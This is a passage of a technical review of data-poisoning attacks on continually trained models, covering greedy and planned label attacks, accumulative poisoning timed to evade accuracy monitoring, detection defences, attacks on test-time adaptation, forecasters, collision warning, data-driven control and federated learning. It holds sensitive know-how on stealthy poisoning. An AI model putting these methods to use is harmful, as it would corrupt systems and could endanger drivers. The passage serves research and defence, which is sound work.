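The attacker changes labels a lot when the batch has a strong effect on the student and little when it doesn't. For normally distributed inputs, $m$ averages 1 and $m^2$ averages $1 + 2/B$. Setting the student's average movement to zero gives the formula that Margiotta and colleagues derive:

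$$d = \frac{1}{\dfrac{CB}{B+2}+1}.$$

The table gives the results for $C = 1$, leaving out the student's fluctuations around its average position. Costs are given as fractions of the cost of doing nothing.

| Batch size | Student's share of the way | Average $u$ | Cost per step, greedy | Cost per step, best constant attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.25 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 55% | 0.45 | 45% | 50% |
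| Very large | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |

The student moves further with one item per update than with large batches, although the attacker changes the labels half as much on average. In a large batch, influential and uninfluential items average out, and the attacker has to apply the same $u$ to all of them.

Under label flipping, the average student crosses the halfway point at $C = 1 + 2/B$. With single-item batches this happens at $C = 3$, so the attack succeeds even when the penalty for changing labels is three times the large-batch limit of $C = 1$. The student also fluctuates more when batches are small and sometimes ends up on the other side of the halfway point. Its average accuracy therefore falls smoothly with $C$, and the drop becomes sharper as batches grow.

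Larger batches give limited protection, because an attacker who can choose a separate $u$ for each item gets the same result at any batch size as with single-item batches. Margiotta and colleagues show that, for small step sizes, the attacker can treat each item as if it were alone in the batch, so the extra computation is modest.

Clean data that the attacker can't touch protect the student better. If the attacker controls only a fraction $q$ of each batch, and chooses $u$ as though the rest didn't exist, the student settles at

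$$d = \frac{1}{\dfrac{CB}{qB+2}+1}.$$

At $C = 1$ and $B = 100$, controlling a tenth of the labels moves the student 11% of the way, compared with 50% for all of them. In large batches, flipping the student's predictions requires $C$ to be below $q$. The shift is still permanent, however long clean data keep arriving alongside the poisoned items. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) makes a related distinction for models that learn one task after another. An attack counts as frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to time. If that number grows more slowly, the model still converges under a defence that checks each task against others.

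### Greedy against the other three attacks

Margiotta and colleagues compared the strategies on three students with 10 inputs each: the linear model, a perceptron that passes the weighted sum of its inputs through an S-shaped function, and a two-layer network with 100 hidden units. Each batch had one item, and $C$ was 1. Each attack ran on ten streams of 100,000 steps, and only the last 1,000 steps counted towards the cost.

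On the linear model and the perceptron, the clairvoyant attack had the lowest cost, followed closely by the greedy attack, then the learned policy and finally the constant attack. The greedy attack usually changed labels slightly more than the clairvoyant one on the same stream. It changed them less in the few cases where the clairvoyant attacker made a very large change that would help it later. On the linear model, the two attacks moved the student along almost identical paths.

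For the linear student, theory predicts that the greedy attacker nearly matches one with full foresight. To hold the student at a share $d$, the attacker needs the average of $m u$ to equal $d$, which takes the least effort when $u$ is proportional to $m$. The weighted greedy attack already has this form, and tuning its weight gives the best value of $d$. If each update moves the student only a little, differences between individual future items average out over the student's memory, so knowing them in advance barely helps. Seeing the current item helps much more. With single-item batches, a constant attacker, which ignores the current item, needs twice as much effort per step, as the table above shows.

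Margiotta and colleagues report no clairvoyant result for the two-layer network because finding the best sequence is a highly non-convex problem, which they considered infeasible to solve. The greedy attack did best of the three remaining strategies, but its distance from the optimum is unknown.

The learned policy also had a handicap on the network. It would ideally take the whole state as input, but the 10 inputs and 1,100 weights were too many for TD3 to handle, so the agent received only the 100 weights of the last layer. This restriction may have been mild, since the target in this test differed from the teacher only in having the signs of its last-layer weights reversed.

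TD3 starts without the student's update rule, while the greedy attacker is given the rule and has only one number to tune. The comparison therefore gives no reason to prefer the greedy attack when the rule is unknown. For a long-running attack with a known rule, training a policy brought no benefit on these students and took far more data and computation.

### Tests on images

The experiments on real data used only the greedy attack. The students learned to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s in the MNIST dataset, or cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. A teacher network trained on the same task supplied the clean labels, and small random rotations varied each image each time it was used.

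For the digits, Margiotta and colleagues used LeNet, a small image-recognition network, and a logistic regression model with 10 compressed features. Both models updated all their parameters during the attack. For the photographs, they used two larger networks already trained to recognise images, VGG11 and ResNet18, and only the last layer of each kept learning.

The image students behaved much like the linear one. Their accuracy collapsed once $C$ fell below a critical value, and small batches helped the attacker. VGG11 and ResNet18 also had weight decay, which shrinks the weights towards zero. As a result, these two networks never quite matched the teacher when $C$ was high, or the target when $C$ was low.

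These tests provide limited evidence about deep networks. In VGG11 and ResNet18, only the last layer kept learning. It had 10 inputs and one output, so the attacked part was about as large as the perceptron. LeNet was the only deep network that kept learning in all its layers, but each of its results comes from a single run because tuning the weight on the next model took so long.

### Why the greedy attack failed in one study and succeeded in the other

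The two studies use "greedy" for different attacks. Zhang and colleagues weight the next model by $\lambda$ alone, as if its benefit disappeared after one step. With $\kappa = 0.02$ and $C = 1$, that attack would move the linear student only 2% of the way with large batches and 6% with single items. Increasing the weight from 1 to 50 raises these figures to 50% and 75%, so the weight alone can explain most of the disagreement.

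The label attack is also an easier problem, because $u$ only determines how far to move each label and the target determines the direction. An attacker who changes up to 30 features must also choose a direction, and the best direction for the next update may be a poor one for later updates. A larger weight could also weaken the attack in logistic regression, where making an item more extreme can reduce its effect on the model. Neither study tried a weighted greedy attack on features, so such an attack might still perform much worse than planning.

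Zhang and colleagues also add up costs from the start of the attack, while Margiotta and colleagues measure them after the student has settled. As with the running average, the weighted greedy attack is too aggressive at first, and its first-step cost is almost twice that of doing nothing. This makes little difference in the large-batch linear case, where the total discounted cost is only about 3% above that of the best plan with $\gamma = 0.995$ and a student that starts at the teacher. For the running average with $\gamma = 0.99$, it was 12% above, which is still far better than the untuned greedy attack. Measuring at the steady state makes the greedy attack look slightly better but doesn't account for its success.

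A single weight works here because progress towards the target is visible in the next model, and the weight only has to reflect how long that progress lasts. A single weight can't help with changes that bring no benefit at first but a large one later.

### Preparing a network for a sudden collapse

In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) designed an attack that consists mostly of such changes. They assume that the operator monitors the model's accuracy and stops training if it declines, so a greedy attacker who lowers it a little with every batch would soon be caught. Their attacker uses many updates to make the model fragile while keeping its accuracy roughly normal, then destroys the accuracy with one final batch, the trigger.

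The idea follows from what a single gradient step does. If $L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on held-out data and $L_{\text{trig}}$ the loss on the trigger batch, a step on the trigger changes the held-out loss to about

$$L_{\text{val}}(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{trig}}(\theta).$$

In a healthy model, the two gradients point in similar directions, so their inner product is positive and training on the batch lowers the held-out loss. The attacker uses the earlier updates to move $\theta$ to where the inner product is strongly negative, so that training on the trigger raises the held-out loss even if the trigger is clean.

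Each preparatory batch should therefore have a gradient similar to the clean batch's, to preserve accuracy, but also push the parameters in the direction that lowers the product. Pang and colleagues combine the two directions with a fixed weight and perturb the batch so that its gradient matches the combination. They evaluate the product at the current model, as a stand-in for the model that will eventually receive the trigger, which doesn't exist yet. Each step is thus greedy, although its objective includes the later collapse. The attacker has to know the trigger batch in advance, which is easiest for someone who supplies it.

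The victim was a ResNet-18 with all layers trainable, already trained for 40 epochs on clean CIFAR-10 images. The table shows test accuracy before and after the single update on the trigger.

| What the attacker alters | Preparation | Trigger | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | No | Perturbed | 83.4% | 80.5% |
| Images | Yes | Clean | 80.9% | 76.9% |
| Images | Yes | Perturbed, re-optimised throughout | 81.2% | 70.1% |
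| Gradients | No | Poisoned | 83.4% | 72.1% |
| Gradients | Yes, 1,000 updates | Clean | 82.1% | 27.7% |

The fall to 27.7% comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices compute gradients on their own data and send them to a server. An attacker there can send almost any gradient up to a length limit, which allows much more freedom than altering images. Across the image tests with preparation, the final step caused a drop of about 2 to 12 percentage points. Some of the larger drops also involved raising the victim's momentum, a training setting that carries part of each update over into the next. Someone who only contributes data couldn't change that setting. In the table, both rows with a perturbed image trigger allow each pixel to change by up to a tenth of its range, the largest limit tested.

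Lowering the limit on gradient length weakens the attack. After the same preparation, accuracy was 69.5% when the limit was lowered from 10 to 1, and 81.0% when it was lowered to 0.1. But limits this strict also slow ordinary training.

Pang and colleagues' attack took only 2.47 seconds to prepare each batch of 100 images on one graphics card, using ten optimisation steps per batch, compared with 2.33 seconds for the ordinary poisoning attack. Zhang and colleagues' planner could take minutes per step for victims with at most a few dozen parameters, while ResNet-18 has millions. Pang and colleagues avoid planning the whole sequence by choosing in advance a property of the model that will make the final step destructive.

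### Detecting the preparation with an old copy of the model

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, look for preparatory items by comparing the current model with an older copy. The attacker optimises each item against the current model, so the two versions' outputs should differ more on that item than on a clean one. They call this difference Memorization Discrepancy.

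Comparing a ResNet with a copy of itself from 28 epochs earlier (an epoch is one pass through the training data) gave an average discrepancy of 0.73 for clean items and 4.02 for poisoned ones. The age of the copy matters, since on VGG-11 a copy from only four epochs earlier gave a smaller discrepancy for poisoned items than for clean ones.

Their defence changes suspicious images instead of discarding them. If an item's discrepancy is above a threshold, the defence adjusts the image to fit its label better until the discrepancy is low enough. They compared this with gradient clipping, which limits the length of each gradient, and with a form of adversarial training that adjusts every image. The CIFAR-10 model started at 86.3% accuracy.

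| Defence | After 100 clean batches | After preparation | After the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 75.7% | 50.4% |
| Gradient clipping | 86.2% | 79.7% | 75.1% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 80.1% | 75.3% |
| Selective correction | 84.7% | 81.2% | 77.3% |

Gradient clipping provides most of the protection, is simple, and gave the best result on clean data. Under attack, selective correction adds about two points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a harder version with 100 classes), but only half a point on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

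The attack in this simulation was also less stealthy than its name suggests. The preparation ended when the training loss crossed a preset limit, which took one batch without a defence and three with any of the defences in the table. By then the undefended model had lost more than ten points. Adversarial training looks better under attack than on clean data because the attack was short, while the clean run gave adversarial training a hundred batches to harm the model.

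An attacker who knows about the check can try to keep the discrepancy low, but doing so limits the harm. In a test without a defence, the model ended at 51.3% accuracy when the attacker ignored the discrepancy and at 74.9% under the strictest constraint Zhu and colleagues tried.

### Networks that adapt while in use

The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* still listed the gradual poisoning of continually updated models as a direction for future research. One branch of that research deals with test-time adaptation, in which a deployed network keeps adjusting to users' unlabelled inputs. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who sends some of these inputs, can't see anyone else's and knows only the network's original weights. The attacker trains a substitute model to imitate the deployed network's answers and uses it to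 craft the next poisoned inputs.

TENT adapts a network by making its predictions more confident. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the strongest attack on TENT raised the error on other users' images from 19.7% to 73.9%, compared with 43.8% without adaptation. Using the network's actual current weights instead of the substitute gave almost the same result, 73.6%. So an attacker may not need to see $\theta_t$ if the victim's answers reveal enough about it.

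The same attack barely affected CoTTA, whose error rose from 16.5% to 17.5%. CoTTA keeps a slow-moving average of its weights, which Su and colleagues consider one of several promising defences. However, their attacker optimises each batch for its immediate effect, which achieves little against a running average with a long memory, even where an attacker who planned ahead could do much more. When they sent the poisoned batches in consecutive runs instead of spreading them evenly, CoTTA's error reached 20.9%, compared with 16.2% without an attack. They didn't test an attacker who plans for the slow average, so CoTTA may be less secure than it appears from these figures.

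*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) presents an attack that makes a network misclassify only inputs that carry a chosen visual pattern. The attacker prepares the poisoned inputs in advance by simulating many random batches on the original network. The attack succeeds about 90% of the time, even though the attacker never sees the adapted weights, and the network's other predictions stay close to normal.

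## Forecasters and controllers whose behaviour the attacker must first estimate

Zhang and colleagues gave their planner the victim's exact update rule, so it could be wrong only about the data. An attacker without that rule must model the system from observations, and any error in the model affects every plan. In *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (2019), Chen and Zhu tested such an attacker on forecasters. An autoregressive model predicts the next values of a series, such as temperature or sales, from its most recent values. The attacker changes the environment that produces the series so that the forecasts follow a target trajectory chosen in advance. Larger changes carry a higher penalty.

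The forecaster is trained before this attack starts, and its parameters never change. The experiments are therefore evidence about planning with a wrong model, not about corrupting a model's training. When the attacker stops, the altered values soon drop out of the forecaster's input, so any lasting effect has to come from the environment.

### Steering the forecasts of a trained model

The state $s_t$ holds as many recent values of the series as the environment and the forecaster need, plus a constant entry of 1 that lets the target appear in the cost. If the environment is linear, the state follows

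$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + e\,u_t + \text{noise},$$

where the matrix $A$ carries the series forward and the vector $e$ adds the attacker's push $u_t$ to the newest value. With a linear forecaster, every forecast is a weighted sum of the entries of $s_t$, even several steps ahead, because the model simply feeds its own forecasts back in. The squared distance from the target can then be written as $s_t^\top W_t s_t$ for some matrix $W_t$, and the attacker minimises the expected sum of $s_t^\top W_t s_t + r u_t^2$, where $r$ sets the penalty for pushing.

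The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) solves this problem exactly. It works backwards from the end of the attack, starting with $M_T = W_T$:

$$M_t = W_t + A^\top M_{t+1}A - \frac{A^\top M_{t+1}e\,e^\top M_{t+1}A}{r+e^\top M_{t+1}e}, \qquad u_t = -\frac{e^\top M_{t+1}A\,s_t}{r+e^\top M_{t+1}e}.$$

This is the matrix version of the recursion for the running average, and zero-mean noise again doesn't affect the attacker's rule. The attacker can compute every $M_t$ before the attack, and each push is then a weighted sum of the entries of the current state.

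In a test with linear models, Chen and Zhu found a total cost of 133.9 without an attack, 11.5 with the LQR attack and 1,492 with the greedy attack, which is about eleven times the cost without an attack. The greedy attack did much worse here than in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, where it slightly outperformed no attack.

A greedy attacker can always choose a push of zero, so it never makes a push that it expects to raise the immediate cost. The extra cost must come from the after-effects of earlier pushes. Suppose a forecaster predicts tomorrow's temperature as 0.4 times today's reading plus 0.5 times yesterday's, with all temperatures measured as differences from normal. The weather stays normal, but the attacker can heat or cool the air around the thermometer and wants a forecast of 1 degree above normal. Missing the target by 1 degree counts as much as a push of 10 degrees.

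On the first day the greedy attacker heats the air by 2.4 degrees. On the second day that reading has the larger weight of 0.5 and would push the forecast above the target, so the attacker cools the air by 0.4 degrees. The low reading then lowers the next forecast, and the attacker has to heat the air by 2.8 degrees. The swings grow by 18% a day, and on day 20 the attacker cools the air by 27 degrees. Over those 20 days the total cost is about 2,970, compared with 2,000 for doing nothing and about 56 for heating the air by a constant 1.1 degrees.

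Putting more weight on the next forecast fixed the greedy attack on the running average, but it worsens the attack here because the swings then grow by up to 25% a day. A weight less than a quarter as large would stop the growth, but the forecasts would stay further from the target. Whether a greedy attack needs more or less weight therefore depends on how a push affects later steps, so an attacker who doesn't know the system can't tell in advance.

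The greedy attack isn't always this bad. On a series of gross national product, the attacker's cost was $6.87 \times 10^{-4}$ without an attack, $3.23 \times 10^{-4}$ with the greedy attack and $3.03 \times 10^{-4}$ with the planned one, only 6% lower than with the greedy attack.

### Estimating the system during the attack

If the environment or the forecaster is nonlinear, the recursion no longer applies, so Chen and Zhu use MPC with iterative LQR as the solver. Iterative LQR starts from a guessed sequence of pushes, computes the path the system would take, and approximates the dynamics near that path as linear. It then solves the resulting LQR problem and repeats the process from the improved path.

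The black-box attacker doesn't know how the environment evolves or how the forecaster works. It first fits a model to a record of the system's behaviour (system identification), then applies MPC to that model. Because it replans at every step, it can also refit the model each time, using the system's response to its last perturbation. This gives it a clear advantage over the attacker on the running average that assumed the wrong learning rate and never corrected it.

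The black-box attack had a total cost of 4.20, almost three times the 1.43 of an oracle that knew the true models. The black-box attacker had to estimate those models, but it also planned only 5 steps ahead while the oracle planned 10, and the shorter horizon may have caused part of the difference. A short horizon can still be a sensible choice with a rough model, as Jiang and colleagues showed for small decision problems. Testing the oracle with a 5-step horizon would have separated the two effects.

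The ratio would probably also be lower in a longer attack. An attacker has the least data, and so presumably the worst model, in the first few steps, and those steps would count for less. The total of 4.20 is therefore better evidence that an attacker can learn a system while attacking it than of how much an attacker generally loses by not knowing the system in advance.

*Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems* (Ma, Sharp and colleagues, 2021) uses MPC to attack another system with fixed rules. A forward collision warning system alerts a driver who is about to hit the car ahead. The system in this paper uses a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the other car's position and motion and corrects it with each new measurement. Because earlier measurements still affect the estimate, the attacker has to start manipulating measurements before the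 moment when the warning should be false or late. In simulated driving, the planned manipulation changed the warnings as intended and could lead a distracted driver into a collision.

### A victim that plans ahead

In *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the victim uses MPC, not the attacker. Data-driven predictive control treats every possible future as a weighted combination of segments of recorded behaviour, without an explicit model of the machine it steers. At each planning step, it looks for weights that match the last few measurements and produce the best future. In the experiments, it matched 6 measurements and planned 25 steps. The attacker leaves the old recordings unchanged and adds a small perturbation $p$ to the recent measurements, so that the controller plans the inputs the attacker wants.

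The attacker's problem contains the victim's whole planning problem, because every choice of $p$ leads to a different plan. Solving it exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Yu and colleagues use implicit differentiation instead. At the victim's best plan $\xi$, a set of equations $F(\xi, p) = 0$ holds, and it must still hold after a small change in $p$. This gives the slope of the plan without a formula for the plan itself:

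$$\frac{\partial \xi}{\partial p} = -\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial \xi}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial p}.$$

The attacker solves the victim's problem once with $p = 0$, computes the slope, and puts the whole permitted perturbation in the direction that helps most. On a simulated quadrotor (a small four-propeller drone) meant to fly in a circle, the attack caused more than ten times the tracking error that random perturbations did. The controller was less sensitive when it steered two masses connected by springs.

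Random perturbations are a weak comparison. The quadrotor attack changes 36 numbers at once, and a random change of 36 numbers typically has only a sixth of its length in any particular direction. Choosing the direction should therefore by itself account for much of the gap between the attack and random perturbations. Yu and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows every setting of the controller, so that they can estimate the worst case, and they leave attacks with partial knowledge to future work.

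### One transformation for data that don't exist yet

An attacker can also avoid both replanning and training a policy by choosing a single transformation in advance and applying it to every item as it arrives. Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, developed such an attack on engineers who design a controller from recorded data. The engineer feeds known inputs $v_t$ into a machine and records its state $x_t$, a list of sensor readings. The machine follows

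$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + G v_t + w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is random noise and the engineer doesn't fully know $A$ and $G$. From the recording the engineer calculates a matrix $K$, and the finished controller then sets the input to $v_t = K x_t$. The attacker can alter the sensor readings during the recording but not the inputs, and the attack ends before the engineer installs the controller.

Unlike the attacks on forecasters, this attack corrupts what the victim learns. But the engineer learns once, from the complete recording, so the attacker has no changing model to observe.

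The engineer checks the recording with an anomaly score. For each model that fits their prior knowledge, the engineer adds up the squared errors of its one-step predictions, measured relative to the usual size of the noise. The score is the lowest total. A high score means that no plausible machine could have produced the data.

The attacker replaces each reading $x_t$ with $\tilde x_t = R x_t$, where the matrix $R$ stays the same throughout. Multiplying the equation for the machine by $R$ gives

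$$\tilde x_{t+1} = (R A R^{-1})\,\tilde x_t + (R G)\,v_t + R w_t.$$

The altered data are exactly what a different linear machine would have produced. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise, which describes how large the noise in each reading is and how the readings vary together, the transformed noise looks normal as long as

$$R^\top \Sigma^{-1} R = \Sigma^{-1}.$$

After rescaling by the noise, $R$ is then a rotation or a reflection. The engineer's prior knowledge must also allow $RAR^{-1}$ exactly when it allows $A$. Under these conditions, the attack does not change the anomaly score for any recording of any length, including data the attacker has never seen.

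Tsuboi and colleagues also prove the converse for all attacks that multiply each reading by a matrix and add an offset, where both can follow a schedule over time. If the engineer has no prior knowledge of $G$ and the set of possible matrices $A$ meets two mild conditions, only a constant matrix without an offset can preserve the score for all data. For example, if a steady input holds a machine in one position, changing the matrix between two readings would make the machine appear to move. An attacker who adjusts the transformation during the stream may still escape detection on a particular recording, but this is not guaranteed.

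### A controller built for the wrong machine

The simplest case is $R = -I$, which reverses the sign of every reading. The engineer then estimates $A$ correctly but gets the sign of $G$ wrong, so an LQR design produces $-K$ instead of $K$ and the controller does the opposite of what it should.

The harm comes from the attack ending. If the attacker kept transforming the readings after installation, they would match the machine the controller was designed for, and the controller would keep the machine stable. Once the true readings return, the controller applies responses meant for a different state.

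The conditions for keeping the score unchanged involve the noise and the engineer's prior knowledge, but not the true $A$ and $G$. An attacker who estimates $A$ and $G$ poorly may therefore choose a transformation that does little damage, but it will still pass the check. A wrong estimate of $\Sigma$ is more dangerous because the transformed noise may then look abnormal, although reversing every sign is safe for any $\Sigma$. The study doesn't test such errors, since its attacker knows the true system, the design method, the anomaly score, the prior knowledge and $\Sigma$.

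Even with all this knowledge, the attacker has no guarantee of causing damage. The attacker chooses $R$ by optimising the result on one dataset, and Tsuboi and colleagues note that $R$ may be less effective on another. The damage should carry over if the data have little noise and the inputs vary enough to reveal the whole system, because any such recording should lead the engineer to nearly the same wrong model. This is less certain for short, noisy recordings.

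To find $R$, the attacker repeatedly changes it in the direction that increases the damage and then replaces the result with the nearest permitted matrix. With four sensor readings per step, $R$ has only six adjustable angles, however long the recording is. During the attack, the attacker only multiplies each step's readings by $R$, which is even faster than evaluating a learned policy.

### Results on a suspension system

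The numerical test used a recording of 15 steps and a model of a vehicle suspension with four state variables and two inputs. It measured damage by the spectral radius, the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks per step. Disturbances die out only if this factor is below 1. The suspension had a spectral radius of 0.99 without a controller and 0.924 with one designed from clean data.

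The table compares the new attack with random noise and with I-DGSM, an earlier method that uses gradients to adjust each reading separately. In this comparison, I-DGSM could change each reading by at most 1% or 20% of the largest reading.

| Attack | Spectral radius | Anomaly score | Total size of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant transformation | 2.674 | practically 0 | 23.2 |
| Random noise | 0.948 | 60,200 | 16.4 |
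| I-DGSM, 1% limit | 1.143 | 3,010 | 1.5 |
| I-DGSM, 20% limit | 1.234 | 22,100 | 21.4 |

At a spectral radius of 2.674, a disturbance grows more than a hundredfold in five steps. The constant transformation's score of practically zero reflects the noise-free test data, which would also have scored zero without an attack. With noise of the size the detector assumes, clean recordings would score about 36 on average and rarely more than 60. The other three attacks would still stand out clearly, so the constant transformation's advantage doesn't depend on the lack of noise.

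This result depends on a very lenient detector. The engineer in this test had no prior knowledge and accepted any linear system that fitted the data. A suspension engineer would know which way the body moves when an actuator pushes it, and that a velocity reading should match the change in position. Most rotations would violate that knowledge. The theorem also assumes that the engineer knows nothing about $G$, and Tsuboi and colleagues name more restrictive prior knowledge as future work.

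The changes to the data are also large, so an engineer who compared the recording with an older one, or with a second sensor, might notice the transformation even though the anomaly score doesn't change. When the attacker added a penalty for moving $R$ away from the identity matrix, which leaves the data unchanged, the damage fell quickly. Changes with a total size of 15.6 still gave a spectral radius of 1.657, but changes of 9.0 gave 0.990, and the system stayed stable. For small changes, I-DGSM does more harm.

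*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) gives a guarantee about damage rather than detection. It shows how to alter a dataset, without a model of the system, so that the controller designed from it is certain to destabilise the machine. But the attacker constructs the attack offline, before the engineer designs the controller, rather than altering live sensor readings one by one.

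## Attack policies trained in simulation for federated learning and recommenders

The attacks on forecasters required estimating a small system from its past behaviour. In federated learning, the target can be a neural network with millions of parameters, and most of its training data stay on devices the attacker can't read. Pang and colleagues simulated this setting in one of their tests. In each round, the server sends the shared model to a few participants and combines the gradients they return into one update. Companies have applied this method to consumer products, credit risk and drug discovery, where participants don't want to hand over their data.

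*Learning to Attack Federated Learning* (Li, Sun and Zheng, 2022) trains an attack policy in a simulated copy of a federated learning system. The attackers pose as participants and send corrupted updates rather than corrupted data.

### What the attackers send and what they know

If the server selects $w$ participants and they send the updates $g_1,\dots,g_w$, the shared model changes by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\mathrm{Aggr}(g_1,\dots,g_w),$$

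where $\mathrm{Aggr}$ is the aggregation rule, in the simplest case an average. An attacker can send any list of numbers as its $g$. It pays no perturbation cost, but many servers use a robust aggregation rule, which ignores or shrinks updates that look unusual.

In the main experiments, 20 of the 100 participants were malicious, and the server selected 10 participants at random in each of 1,000 rounds. On average, two of the 10 are attackers. About one round in ten has no attackers, and about one in forty has five or more.

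The attackers cooperate fully. They know the learning rate, the number of participants, how many the server selects, the number of rounds and the aggregation rule, and they receive the current model whenever the server selects one of them. They don't know the other participants' data or updates. Li and colleagues consider this realistic, although an operator doesn't need to publish its aggregation rule.

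The policy's reward is the increase in the model's loss from one attack to the next. Rewards are not discounted, so they add up to the final loss minus the initial loss, and only the damage at the end counts.

### Estimating, simulating and attacking during one training run

The attackers behave normally at first. They estimate the rough average gradient on the participants' data from the difference between two versions of the shared model, then search for artificial examples that would have produced a similar gradient. This technique, gradient inversion, is usually used to recover private images. Here the examples only have to resemble the participants' data as a whole, which is easier.

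The attackers then simulate the server and the honest participants on these examples and train a policy with TD3, the method that Margiotta and colleagues used on small victims. Simulated rounds are quick because the attackers don't have to wait for other participants' devices. Li and colleagues assumed that a real round takes 72 seconds and that the whole federated training run lasts 20 hours. Their simulator ran up to 80,000 rounds on one graphics card in 8 hours, the time that 400 real rounds would take.

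The attack starts at round 100, once the data estimate is finished, which takes about two hours. Policy training continues until round 400, and the attackers always use the latest version of the policy. Choosing an update takes about six seconds, well under the length of a round.

To keep training feasible, Li and colleagues show the policy only part of the victim, as Margiotta and colleagues did with their two-layer network. The policy receives the parameters of the last hidden layer and the number of attackers selected in that round. A separate search then finds an update direction that raises the loss on the estimated data, and the policy only sets at most three numbers: how long the search runs, how large the update is, and how closely it must resemble an ordinary update. All selected attackers send the same update.

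### Accuracy under robust aggregation

Li and colleagues tested four aggregation rules. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. The clipped median limits the length of every update and then takes the middle value for each parameter. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. FLTrust compares each update with one the server computes from a small trusted dataset, and gives more weight to those that agree with it.

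The table shows the model's approximate accuracy after the learned attack. EMNIST is a dataset of handwritten letters and digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothes.

| Data | Aggregation rule | Accuracy under the learned attack | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Krum | 10% | 10% |
| MNIST | Clipped median | 50% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Krum | 10% | 10% |
| EMNIST | Krum | 2% | 2% |
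| EMNIST | FLTrust, trusted data known to the attackers | 50% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Krum | 9.5% | 10% |

Krum failed completely on all four datasets. The clipped median did better, but the digit classifier was still wrong half the time.

The learned attack was compared with three attacks that each look only one round ahead. The first makes the combined update point away from the true gradient. The second solves an optimisation problem in every round to push the model off course. The third takes gradient steps that increase the loss on the attackers' own data, then multiplies the result by a fixed factor. The first two also had information about the honest participants' updates, which the learned policy never received. The learned attack still did more damage in almost every comparison. Against the geometric median, the second attack eventually did similar damage but took much longer.

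Li and colleagues attribute the learned policy's advantage to long-term planning. In one run, the server happened to select five attackers near round 200, and accuracy fell sharply under every attack. It soon recovered under the short-sighted attacks but stayed low under the learned policy.

In another test, the learned attack worked with 8 attackers among 100 participants but not with 7. The short-sighted attacks that Li and colleagues compared it with achieved little even with 10. The exact threshold probably depends on the random draw of participants, which they kept the same for all attacks. Even 8% is a lot in a large system, since an attacker would need 800,000 malicious devices to reach that share of an app with ten million users.

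### How much of the damage comes from the policy

The learned attack combines a search for a harmful direction with a policy that adjusts the search. The third comparison attack uses a similar search with fixed settings, so part of the learned attack's advantage may come from better settings rather than foresight. In experiments by Margiotta and colleagues, a single well-chosen weight made greedy label attacks nearly optimal. An attack with settings tuned in the simulator and then fixed would be the natural comparison, but the study of the learned attack doesn't include one.

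In a small synthetic test, the victim model had only 28 parameters, so Li and colleagues could also train a policy that chose the whole update.

| Attack | Accuracy, clipped median | Accuracy, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Pointing away from the true gradient | 96.7% | 100% |
| Round-by-round optimisation | 89.0% | 100% |
| Learned, two settings | 88.0% | 100% |
| Learned, all 28 numbers | 68.9% | 68.9% |

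When the learned policy chose only two settings, it did hardly better than the round-by-round attack. When it chose all 28 numbers, it reduced accuracy to what Li and colleagues call the worst case for this problem. Compressing the actions therefore removed most of the advantage. The full version is infeasible on large networks, so nobody knows how much stronger an uncompressed policy would be there, and the aggregation rules may be weaker than the results on images suggest.

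On the same synthetic data, foresight mattered more when there were few attackers. Under Krum with 20 attackers, the short-sighted attacks lowered accuracy to between 69% and 70%, about as low as the learned attack did. With only 5 attackers, the short-sighted attacks did no damage, while the learned attack still lowered accuracy to 68.9%. With so few attackers, the server selects none of them in 58% of rounds, so any damage has to last until one is selected again.

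### When the simulator is wrong

The attack on MNIST was only slightly weaker when the attackers skipped the data estimate and trained on their own 200 images. The model's accuracy was as high as 20%, compared with less than 10% under the full method. An attacker with no labelled images, who had to rely on the reconstructed ones, also did better than the short-sighted attacks.

On CIFAR-10, reconstructing images took too long, so the attackers used only their own images. For the Krum result in the table, 500 were enough. Training the policy for this larger network took about 20 hours on the available hardware. An entire training run with 72-second rounds takes the same time, so the policy would have been ready just as the victim's training ended. Li and colleagues expect parallel simulation to solve this.

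When Li and colleagues repeated the MNIST attack with five random seeds, the learned policies' results differed widely at some levels of variation between participants' data, but the worst learned policy still beat the best short-sighted attack. Longer training usually improved the policies, though not steadily, and the attackers used the latest policy even when an earlier one had been better.

FLTrust was the hardest defence to simulate because it depends on the server's trusted data. When the attackers didn't know these data and the data represented the participants well, the attack had little effect. When the trusted data over-represented one class, the attack worked again, though unreliably. These FLTrust tests are the closest the study comes to testing an attacker who is wrong about the defence. The attackers always knew which rule the server used, so it is unclear how well a policy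 trained against Krum would work against a median.

The theory covers only errors in the data. Li and colleagues measure these by the Wasserstein distance $\delta$, which is how far, on average, the estimated items would have to move to become the real ones. Unlike the L1 distance, it counts nearly identical images as close. The theorem assumes that the server averages all updates, that every participant takes part in every round, and that the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount $\alpha$. Neural networks don't have such a loss, and none of the four robust rules simply averages all updates.

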